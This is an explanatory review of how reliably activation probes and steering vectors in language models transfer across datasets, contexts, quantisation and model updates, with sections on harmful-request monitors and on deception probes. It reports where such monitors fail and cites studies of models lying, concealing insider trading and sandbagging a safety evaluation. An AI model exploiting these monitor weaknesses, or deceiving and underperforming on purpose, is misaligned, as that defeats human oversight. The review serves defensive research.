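# How reliable linear probes and steering vectors are when context, tokenisation, quantisation or data change

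## What are linear probes and steering vectors, and how can they fail to transfer?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text to estimate whether the text has some property, such as being a request for something harmful. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a developer adds to those internal numbers while the model runs, to make a behaviour such as refusal or flattery more or less likely. Probes are already in commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google DeepMind runs on user-facing versions of its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper puts the cost of the probes at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of having a second language model check the same requests.

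Researchers first fit both tools on particular texts, in a particular format, and on one copy of the model. Some of this has usually changed by the time they use the tools. Whether the tools still work then depends on exactly what the probe measures or what the steering vector changes in the model.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. Each layer computes an update from the token's own list and those of earlier tokens, and the model adds the update to the token's list. This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the list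 of numbers for one token at one layer, usually recorded from the residual stream.

A word's activation depends on the tokens before it, so the same word has different activations in different contexts. The activation at the last word of a request can therefore carry information about the whole request.

An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Researchers have found that many properties of text correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space, so activations from texts with more of a property lie further along its direction. Probes and steering vectors both rely on this.

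### How a probe computes a score

A linear probe scores an activation h by the formula

s = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each coordinate of h, and b is a fixed offset. The dot means multiplying the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. A high score counts as evidence for the property. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) points out that the probe registers only movement along w, so the score stays the same if an activation moves at right angles to w, however far.

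The method goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which studied image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network to take readings without influencing it. In the image model ResNet-50, their probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest layer they measured.

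There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and searches for the w and b that make the labels of the training examples as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The difference-in-means method needs no search. One averages the activations of the examples that have the property, averages those that lack it, and subtracts:

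w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

An offset can then place the zero point halfway between the two averages. Logistic regression can give little weight to a coordinate that varies a lot within each class and much weight to one that separates the classes cleanly, whereas the difference in means ignores variation within a class. This makes logistic regression more accurate on data like its training data, but it can also give weight to any cue that happened to separate the training examples.

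A text has many tokens but the probe must produce one output, so the experimenter must also choose which token to use or how to combine several. This choice matters most on long inputs.

### How a steering vector changes behaviour

Steering replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering coefficient, sets the dose. A negative α pushes away from the behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists the attractions: steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning (further training on new examples), leaves the model's weights alone and costs little to run.

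In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) gave this line of work one of its names and divided it into reading and control. They also cautioned that a direction that works well for reading a property may not work for controlling it. A successful reading shows only a correlation, so an intervention is needed to show that the direction affects what the model does.

The most widely used recipe for v, contrastive activation addition, comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They wrote pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other ends with the opposite letter. They recorded the activation at that letter, subtracted the second from the first, and averaged over all N pairs:

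v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, answer with the behaviour) − a(question, answer without it)]

The subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts share. The result is again a difference in means, so the same direction can serve as a probe. During generation, the steering vector v, scaled by α, was added at every token position after the user's prompt.

In Llama 2 13B Chat, steering with a coefficient of 1 raised the average probability of the "corrigible" answer, which accepts correction by the developers, from 0.57 to 0.83, and a coefficient of −1 lowered it to 0.45. Steering hardly changed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, which scored 0.63 without steering and 0.60 with a coefficient of 1. Larger coefficients made the generated text worse.

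Steering vectors differ in length, so the same coefficient α can change a model's activations by very different amounts. To compare logistic regression and difference in means fairly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, rescaled each vector so that a coefficient of 1 moved the average example without the behaviour to the average example with it. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression was better at detection on unfamiliar data, while the difference in means was better at steering. With a coefficient of 2 on high-stakes dialogues, the difference in means shifted the model's own yes-or-no verdict about a transcript by 1.34 times the normal gap between the classes, compared with 0.32 for logistic regression. The replies the model then wrote barely changed, according to an automated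 judge. For sycophancy the pattern reversed, which Bajwa and Poesio attribute partly to their data, where the sycophantic and candid replies usually differed only in the last word.

### How to tell whether a probe works

To act on a probe's score, a developer needs a threshold above which the probe raises a flag. The false positive rate is the share of negatives, here harmless requests, that the probe wrongly flags. The miss rate is the share of positives that it fails to flag. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the miss rate. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of the two, with the most weight on false positives in ordinary traffic.

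AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't change it.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss many positives at a usable threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor that combined activations with directly observable features reached an AUROC of 0.957, but caught only 64% of positives at a threshold set to keep false positives within 5%. AUROC averages over all pairs of examples, while a strict threshold depends on the few harmless examples that score highest.

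Probes can also be compared with a text-only baseline, a classifier that receives only the words. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe may only be detecting keywords. Tsatsos ran this comparison on XSTest, a set of prompts in which alarming words occur in both classes. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a Python process (a running program), and its counterpart asks how to kill a person. The best text-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.728, and probes on four models reached 0.878 to 0.931. On prompts from a second benchmark, OR-Bench, the text-only classifier reached 0.640 and the probes reached 0.669 to 0.840, so for one of the four models the probe's advantage was only 0.03.

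### Three failures in two dimensions

In this invented example, activations have two coordinates instead of thousands, and a developer fits a probe on six prompts. The harmless prompts have activations (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 3), and the harmful ones have (4, 2), (5, 1) and (6, 3). The class averages are (1, 2) and (5, 2), so the difference in means is (4, 0). Dividing by 4 gives w = (1, 0), and setting b = −3 makes the score zero halfway between the averages. The score is then the first coordinate minus 3, and the developer sets the threshold at 0.

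Now something changes, and the developer applies the frozen probe, the old one without any refitting.

| What happens | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | AUROC | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | −3, −2, −1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| The signal disappears | −3, −2, −1 | −3, −2, −1 | 0.5 | 0% | 100% |
| The signal moves to the second coordinate | −3, −2, −1 | −3, −2, −1 | 0.5 | 0% | 100% |
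| All scores rise by 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| All scores fall by 4 | −7, −6, −5 | −3, −2, −1 | 1 | 0% | 100% |

When the signal disappears, the harmful prompts land on the same points as the harmless ones, (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 3), so no classifier, linear or not, could separate them at this layer. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports something close to this. Uniformly rounding the activations to four bits reduced accuracy to 0.003 on induction (continuing a pattern from earlier in the text) and 0.000 on retrieval, the two probe tasks. Rotating the coordinates before rounding to the same average number of bits kept accuracy at 0.968 and 0.534, so how much survived depended on the rounding method.

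When the signal moves, the harmful prompts land on (0, 6), (1, 5) and (2, 7). The frozen probe returns the same useless scores as before, but a new difference in means, (0, 4), separates the classes perfectly. Only refitting the probe distinguishes the two cases. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) applied this test to probes that had degraded after the model was fine-tuned, and newly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. In those cases, the information had mostly stayed in the activations, but the old w no longer picked it up.

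The damage depends on how far the direction moves. If the line between the two averages turns by an angle θ, the gap between them along the frozen probe's direction is multiplied by cos θ. At 30° the gap in the example shrinks from 4 to about 3.5, which does little damage. At 90° the gap is gone, and at 180° every harmful prompt scores below every harmless one and AUROC drops to 0. Tsatsos found that further training had turned the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°, while the AUROC of the frozen probes on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027.

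When all scores shift by the same amount, the failure is easy to miss because AUROC can stay at 1 while the probe flags every input or none. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports this kind of failure in released models. Shire and Kim fitted a probe on the base version of Mistral-7B, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then switched to the version that its developer had trained to follow instructions. The false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC only fell from 0.917 to 0.911. Between two releases of the instruction-following model, the scores moved the other way, and the share of harmful prompts above the threshold fell from 74% to 37%, while AUROC again barely changed. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that rewording prompts without changing their meaning can also make a threshold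 unreliable, even when the ranking of scores holds.

The right fix depends on what caused the failure. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, constructed scores with known faults. Refitting the threshold alone recovered 91% of the accuracy lost when a large shift affected all scores equally, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost when the signal weakened relative to the noise. To identify the fault, Varshney recommends regressing the new scores on the old ones. A changed intercept suggests a shift, and a slope below 1 suggests a weaker signal.

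Steering can fail in the same ways. In the example, v = (4, 0), so steering with α = 1 moves the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. If the property has moved to the second coordinate, v points in the wrong direction, and a larger α only disturbs whatever else the first coordinate encodes. A shift common to all activations does less obvious damage, since the steering rule has no threshold. But if the prompt has already moved the activation to (5, 2), steering with α = 1 takes it to (9, 2), well beyond anything in the fitting data. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation of contrastive activation addition: the rule ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, so α alone does not determine the result.

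### What changes between fitting and use

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a tool was fitted on and the data it is later used on. The simplest kind is a change to new texts by other writers on other topics. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Ranking was also worse on OR-Bench, so real cases can combine the failures that the example treats separately.

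Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and that training on long inputs took more than ten times as much compute. Earlier conversation can also change an activation, even when the question stays the same. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers. When a short exchange about "opposite day" came before the questions, the two kinds of answer swapped sides along that direction. Format can matter too, since chat systems wrap each message in markers that the fitting data may have lacked. So can tokenisation, because each activation belongs to a token and the same sentence can be split into different tokens.

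The remaining changes are to the model itself. Developers fine-tune it or replace it with a new release. They also quantise it, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits, often for practical reasons. Tsatsos, for example, loaded his two largest models in 4-bit form so that they would fit in memory. Layers that rescale activations complicate steering because they affect how much of a given dose reaches the rest of the model.

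A researcher can vary one of these seven things while holding the other six fixed, but in a public service several can change at once. A user may paste a long document in an unusual format halfway through a conversation with a quantised model that replaced its predecessor last week, and the probe still has to classify it. A good average over separate tests is weak reassurance, since people who want to get past a monitor will look for the change that defeats it. Kramár and colleagues found that, on most of their tests, their probes matched classifiers that use much more compute, but they acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting their requests.

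## Does a probe trained on one dataset work on another?

A probe trained on one dataset often fails on another, even when it is almost perfect on the data it was trained on. Researchers first found this with probes for truth. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether the statement the model had just read was true. The classifiers failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on statements containing "not". In a passage that Bajwa and Poesio quote, Marks and Tegmark suggested that such classifiers may have picked up "other features that correlate with truth on their training data". Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers were small neural networks, but linear probes turned out to have the same weakness.

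Marks and Tegmark built sets of simple, unambiguous statements about cities, numbers and translations, and found linear directions that separated true from false across topics. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their published accuracies with those of a text-only baseline trained and tested on the same datasets. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons reached 0.97 accuracy on Spanish–English translations in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. The text-only baseline reached 0.49, no better than guessing, so shared wording cannot explain the transfer.

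Probes trained only on "larger than" statements did much worse on "smaller than" statements. Accuracy was 0.07 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the 70-billion one, and the text-only baseline got every statement wrong. This is likely because a probe can score perfectly on "larger than" statements by checking whether the first number is bigger, and that check gives the wrong answer on every "smaller than" statement. The check is useless when the training data includes both kinds of comparison, which may be why the probes trained on both learned something that carried over to translations.

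### Why negation can turn a truth probe upside down

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tracked the negation failure across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on statements without negation. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

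A model that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in 2024 helps to explain this. Let y be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

h ≈ m + y·g + y·p·q

where m is an average activation, g is a direction that tracks truth in both kinds of statement, and q is a direction that tracks truth in ordinary statements and reverses in negated ones. If all the training statements are ordinary, p is always 1, and the difference in means is w = 2(g + q). The training data give no way to tell g from q. On negated statements the true and false averages differ by 2(g − q). If g and q are at right angles, the gap between them along w is

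w · 2(g − q) = 4(|g|² − |q|²)

The probe works on negated statements if g is longer than q, performs at chance if they are equally long, and ranks false negated statements above true ones if q is longer. Poulis and his co-authors used logistic regression, so the formula describes their probes only roughly, but their measurements fit it. At layer 7, q accounted for about 0.38 of the variation related to truth and g for about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and his co-authors had studied, each accounted for about 0.33, and in later layers g accounted for more than q.

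Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on the two-city version reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city version. A probe trained on the five-city version itself reached 0.82, so the activations contained a usable signal that the first probe did not detect. The five-city statements were longer as well as harder, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the poor transfer.

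Other recent results are mixed. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, found that truth probes are sensitive to paraphrases and typing errors. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports good transfer among five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, but not to some kinds of lying. One probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them, so a shared direction exists even where probes trained on a single domain miss it. This doesn't show that the probe would work on a domain left out of its training. Liu and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence that it might, as they found that transfer to other tasks improved when they trained on more than 40 datasets. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites newer work with a similar result.

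### Shortcut learning

A probe can learn any feature that separates the two classes in its training data, even if it isn't the one the experimenter intended. Machine-learning researchers call it shortcut learning when a classifier relies on a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

The formula for negation also applies to other shortcuts. Let g stand for harmfulness and q for a style of phrasing that all the harmful training prompts share. The difference in means contains both. On new data without the phrasing, the gap between the classes shrinks. If the harmless prompts have the phrasing and the harmful ones lack it, the probe can score the harmless prompts as more harmful. Testing on a held-out part of the original dataset will not reveal the problem, because the harmful prompts there have the same phrasing.

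Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes for harmful requests rely on shortcuts. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, on the last layer's activation at the last token. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, accuracy was above 98% in all seven models.

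The probes lost most of that accuracy on harmful prompts from two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions detected 0.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% of those in AdvBench. Probes trained with BeaverTailsEval usually did better, but none detected more than 44%.

The same Llama probe flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, another dataset it had not seen, which is over ten times the share of harmful prompts it flagged in AdvBench. A uniform drop in scores could lower these accuracies, which were measured at a fixed threshold, but it can't fully explain the results because harmful prompts would still score higher than harmless ones. One possible cause is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions, so a probe could have learned to treat instructions as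 harmless.

Wang and colleagues tested how well wording alone separates the datasets by training a naive Bayes classifier, which uses counts of words and short phrases. Its accuracy on held-out prompts ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, so the datasets are easy to tell apart by their wording. The probes may not have used the wording, though, since a probe that detected real harm would also have scored near 100%.

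More direct evidence came from a test in which GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt but kept its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classed only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless rewrites of AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes classed 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The sentence pattern had evidently caused many of the false alarms. This last step reworded only harmless prompts, so it doesn't show how many harmful requests the probes would still catch after rewording.

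Alarming words also triggered the probes, which raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of prompts in the harmless half of XSTest, which includes the question about killing a Python process. Activations can carry the distinction between the two halves, since Tsatsos's probes had separated them far better than a text-only classifier could, but Wang's training data did little to make a probe use it.

The choice of layer or type of classifier does not explain the failure. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the support vector machine on the harmless rewrites, and probes on the middle layer detected at most 46% of the AdvBench prompts in the three models tested. Probes on the first layer were 94% to 98% accurate on the original datasets, but the model has done very little processing by that point, so they can hardly be reading a judgement of harm. The models could judge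 harm when asked directly. When Wang and his co-authors asked three of them whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each dataset.

### When the text gives the behaviour away

A probe may also seem to detect a hidden behaviour when the text already reveals it. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested this on sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy and bias. The system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) or the model's written reasoning, for instance, sometimes revealed the behaviour. Filtering out the tokens that revealed it lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points on a scale of 100, depending on the setting.

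Filtering is an imperfect test because the activations of later tokens can still carry traces of the deleted text. The study therefore also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 (almost exactly chance) for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. The missing text may not account for the whole difference, because this training changes a model's activations as well as its text.

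This matters most to a developer who wants a probe because the text may hide the behaviour they are looking for. If the text states the behaviour openly, another language model could find it by reading. A probe's score on such examples is poor evidence of how well it works when the text doesn't reveal the behaviour.

### What refitting reveals

Refitting a failed probe can show whether the signal has disappeared or only moved. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) examined this in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, using probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct. They trained over 2,000 probes and tested them on four question-answering and two summarisation datasets.

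Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio. One discards a model's answers in order, starting with those the probe rates least reliable, and tracks the average quality of the answers that remain. If A is the area under the resulting curve, then

ratio = (A_probe − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The table shows results for probes of Azaria and Mitchell's design on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, each trained on 1,800 examples.

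| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training examples | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets, including some for the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset for the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets for the other task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset for the other task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

A much simpler method, which uses the probability the model assigned to its own answer, needed no training data and scored 0.57 on short answers. The probe beat it only when training and test data came from the same dataset. On long answers, the simpler method was no better than chance.

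Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes trained and tested within each dataset still did well, so the activations do contain information about correctness on the new datasets despite the drop. They also fitted a linear model that predicts correctness from two combinations of the activation's coordinates. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the rank correlation between its predictions and actual correctness was 0.54 when they fitted it on TriviaQA and 0.27 when they fitted it on summaries. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with long answers, the corresponding correlations were 0.35 and −0.09.

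Each comparison used the same language model and test questions, and varied only the data used to fit the probe's weights. Since the refitted probes worked, the activations still contained information about correctness that the transferred weights did not detect. A probe estimates how likely an answer is to be correct given its activation, and that relation was different in the new dataset.

A single curved relation could produce this pattern, since straight lines fitted to different parts of a curve have different slopes. The result therefore doesn't show that the model represents correctness separately for each dataset. The refitted probe may also have found a shortcut that works in the new dataset rather than correctness itself. In PubMedQA, for example, answers that gave only a yes or no formed a separate group with low correctness scores. Recognising that group would have helped a refitted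 probe, though it was not enough for good performance.

Some of the probes' apparent failure on long answers also came from how the experiment measured correctness. The main experiments used AlignScore, a program that estimates whether an answer agrees factually with a reference. When GPT-5 graded the PubMedQA answers instead, for both training and testing, the probes scored 0.69 on PubMedQA when trained on it, 0.31 when trained on the nine other datasets and 0.46 when trained on summaries. With AlignScore, the corresponding scores were 0.39, 0.04 and 0.19.

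Some design choices affected transfer to a different task much more than performance on the probe's own dataset. Averaged over Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, probes on the middle layer scored 0.58 on their own dataset and probes on the last layer scored 0.52. When trained on a different task, they scored 0.25 and −0.05 respectively. Averaging activations over the whole answer also transferred better than using the last token, with 0.25 against 0.09. A linear probe trained iteratively scored 0.26 on a different task, about as well as Azaria and Mitchell's four-layer network. A linear probe calculated in a single step, without a penalty on large weights, scored only 0.05.

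### When the labels mean different things

Training on many datasets does not help much if each has its own shortcut. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to judge how well essay writers knew a foreign language. They used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages. The probes were trained on the outputs of seven embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for search and comparison. For each test, they left out one collection and trained on the other eight.

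They measured agreement with the official proficiency levels by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises each error by the square of its size. The average over all probes was 0.587 when the test essays came from the same mixture as the training essays, and 0.379 when they came from the collection left out of training. A baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length also became less accurate, and the probes' lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

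The collections differed in topic, language and mix of levels. The Italian one had almost nobody above the intermediate level, so a probe could give a text a lower estimate just because it was in Italian. The levels were also defined differently. One collection averaged three raters' scores, another had 37 people compare essays in pairs, and a third used the level of the student's course. Even a perfect measure of proficiency would disagree with some of these labels. The experiment shows that the probes did not transfer, but not how much of the loss was due to the probes themselves.

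### Probes that did transfer

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used only synthetic texts to train probes to recognise conversations in which a model's response could have serious consequences, such as a request for medical advice. When asked directly for examples, GPT-4o produced texts that relied too much on a few telling words, so the researchers had it first invent pairs of high- and low-stakes situations, then write messages for each in varied tones, lengths, styles and languages. They dropped ambiguous examples and those with the most misleading words.

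The best design on the development data used one learned set of weights to score each token and another to set how much that score counted. Across six test datasets, including medical records, conversations about harmful requests and exchanges in which a model used software tools, its mean AUROC was 0.916 on Llama-3.3-70B, 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B. A text-only baseline trained on the same synthetic messages did far worse on the test data, so the probes had learned more than a list of words.

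The probes still relied on some shortcuts. A harmless message about leaving through an emergency exit got a high score until McKenzie and colleagues deleted the word "emergency". They acknowledge that low-stakes phrases in the training data, such as "minor wound", sometimes misled the probes in serious situations. They also tested the probes on two datasets they had not used in development. On posts about mental health, the probes did worse than nearly all the language models used for comparison, and the researchers don't know why. On a set of deliberately harmful prompts, the probes beat every comparison model except Llama-3.3-70B.

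GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, and the researchers removed ambiguous cases from both. This kept the meaning of "high-stakes" constant but made the test easier than real traffic. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Adding only 32 labelled examples from the test setting to the training data improved the probes significantly.

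The second success comes from a much narrower task. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models a list of eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question asking which action was paired with one of the nouns. They used a probe on the activations at the end of the question to predict the correct action, including when the model answered incorrectly.

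The design removes the obvious shortcuts. Each trial used a fresh random pairing, so the noun alone gave no clue to the action. The researchers also kept the list fixed and changed only the noun in the question. A probe that relied only on which actions were on the list, or which came last, would be right one time in eight. Across 16 models, the probes exceeded that rate by an average of 0.371.

Ravulapalli and colleagues predicted a model's errors from the probe's confidence, which they made negative whenever the probe and the model disagreed. They then froze the probe and changed one thing at a time: the nouns and actions, the distracting text, or the amount of distraction. Under each change, the frozen probe predicted errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models tested, by an average of 0.100 AUROC. With two changes at once, it did better on five of the six. The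 probe may still have become less accurate, because these results only compare it with the model's confidence, which may have deteriorated more.

### What separates the successes from the failures

None of these experiments varied the possible causes one at a time, so any general explanation is an inference. The best-supported explanation is that a probe transfers better when its training data make shortcuts useless. Mixing "larger than" with "smaller than" did this for number comparisons, and random pairing did it for nouns and actions. McKenzie and his co-authors partly did it by filtering. But Wang's datasets left obvious differences in wording between the classes, and the essay collections linked proficiency to language and topic. The number of datasets seems to matter less than whether the same shortcut works in all of them.

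Consistent labels probably also helped. The high-stakes probes had a single labeller, and the noun task had unambiguous answers. The essay collections used several rating methods, and changing the grader considerably altered the results for long answers.

The studies also changed the data by different amounts. The noun task stayed the same under every shift, so its success doesn't show whether a probe would work on, say, a contract that assigns duties to several people. The high-stakes probes were trained on synthetic messages and tested on real medical records, a much larger change, so they are stronger evidence that a probe can learn something general. However, their results are hard to compare with Wang's because McKenzie's headline figure measures ranking, while Wang's measures accuracy at a fixed threshold.

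## How well do deception probes transfer to new kinds of lie?

Deception probes do well on lies that resemble their training examples but often do badly on other kinds, sometimes scoring honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Deception is a hard test because the text alone may not show whether the model lied. If a model says the capital of Australia is Sydney, the statement is false, but it is a lie only if the model believes the capital is Canberra, so a researcher must establish what the model believes before labelling the example.

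*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) accepts three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact. The fact may appear earlier in the conversation, for example in a tool's output. The model may state the fact reliably when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. Or the model may have gone through training in which it could do well only by learning the fact. Someone who reads the transcript can be sure that the model is lying only in the first case.

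Role-play makes it harder to decide what counts as a lie. A model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, which contradicts what it says as an ordinary assistant but fits the character. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count this as a lie because users see the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for it. If lying were defined by the character's beliefs, the probe should instead score the statement as honest. Models can also deceive without saying anything false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026) reports that some models do this reliably, and that probes trained on true and false statements detect it much less well than they detect lies.

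Models rarely lie spontaneously, so researchers usually tell them to. This makes the lies easy to label, but a probe can learn to recognise the instruction or its effects instead of the lie. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one kind of fact reached an AUROC of 1.000 on lies about other kinds in all six tests. However, the lies all followed the same template, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

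### A probe for strategic deception

Much of this research builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). They presented each simple factual statement as a model's reply twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They then fitted logistic regression to the activations of all but the last five tokens of each reply, so the training data might include "The blue whale is the" but not the word that made the statement true or false. A second training set used short role-playing scenarios in which a character had a reason either to lie or to tell the truth.

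The tests were much more complicated than the training data. In one, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones.

Those last figures need some caution. In a summary of the work, Goldowsky-Dill and his co-authors note that the probe fired far less on chat unrelated to deception, so it may partly detect text about deception. A threshold set on ordinary chat could therefore produce many more false alarms on honest answers in suspicious situations. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) could reproduce the reported performance only by following the released code where it differed from the original paper. The paper describes a threshold that flags 1% of whole responses,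 whereas the code used the score that 1% of individual tokens exceeded.

### From one kind of deception to another

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, applied the same training contrast to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested the resulting probe on ten deception datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.689, with 0.984 in a game where the model had been told to deceive and 0.374 on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know. Probes trained on part of each test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained something that separated the classes.

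Natarajan and his co-authors trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, facts, layers and ways of choosing tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and telling partial truths. Choosing one probe for all ten datasets raised the mean AUROC to 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

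The second figure is too high because the researchers picked each best probe using its test results. When they split the datasets in half, the best probe on one half was also best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so chance explains only part of the differences between probes. On new test data they generated for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the top three in only eight.

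Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive. But the two training classes differed only in their instructions, so a probe may instead detect the kind of instruction the model received. The instructions may also explain one of their examples, in which a model playing a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully. The generic probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because it went against the role.

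Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found even clearer reversals in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They supplemented standard training data with examples from DolusChat, a dataset where the system prompt contains a sensitive fact and the reply either reveals it or deceives the user about it. They tested the probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, using four parts of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by open models. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression probes at the deeper of two layers, and for new probes trained within each test dataset.

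| What the model lied about | Transferred probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, in a game of persuasion | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knew the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.82 |
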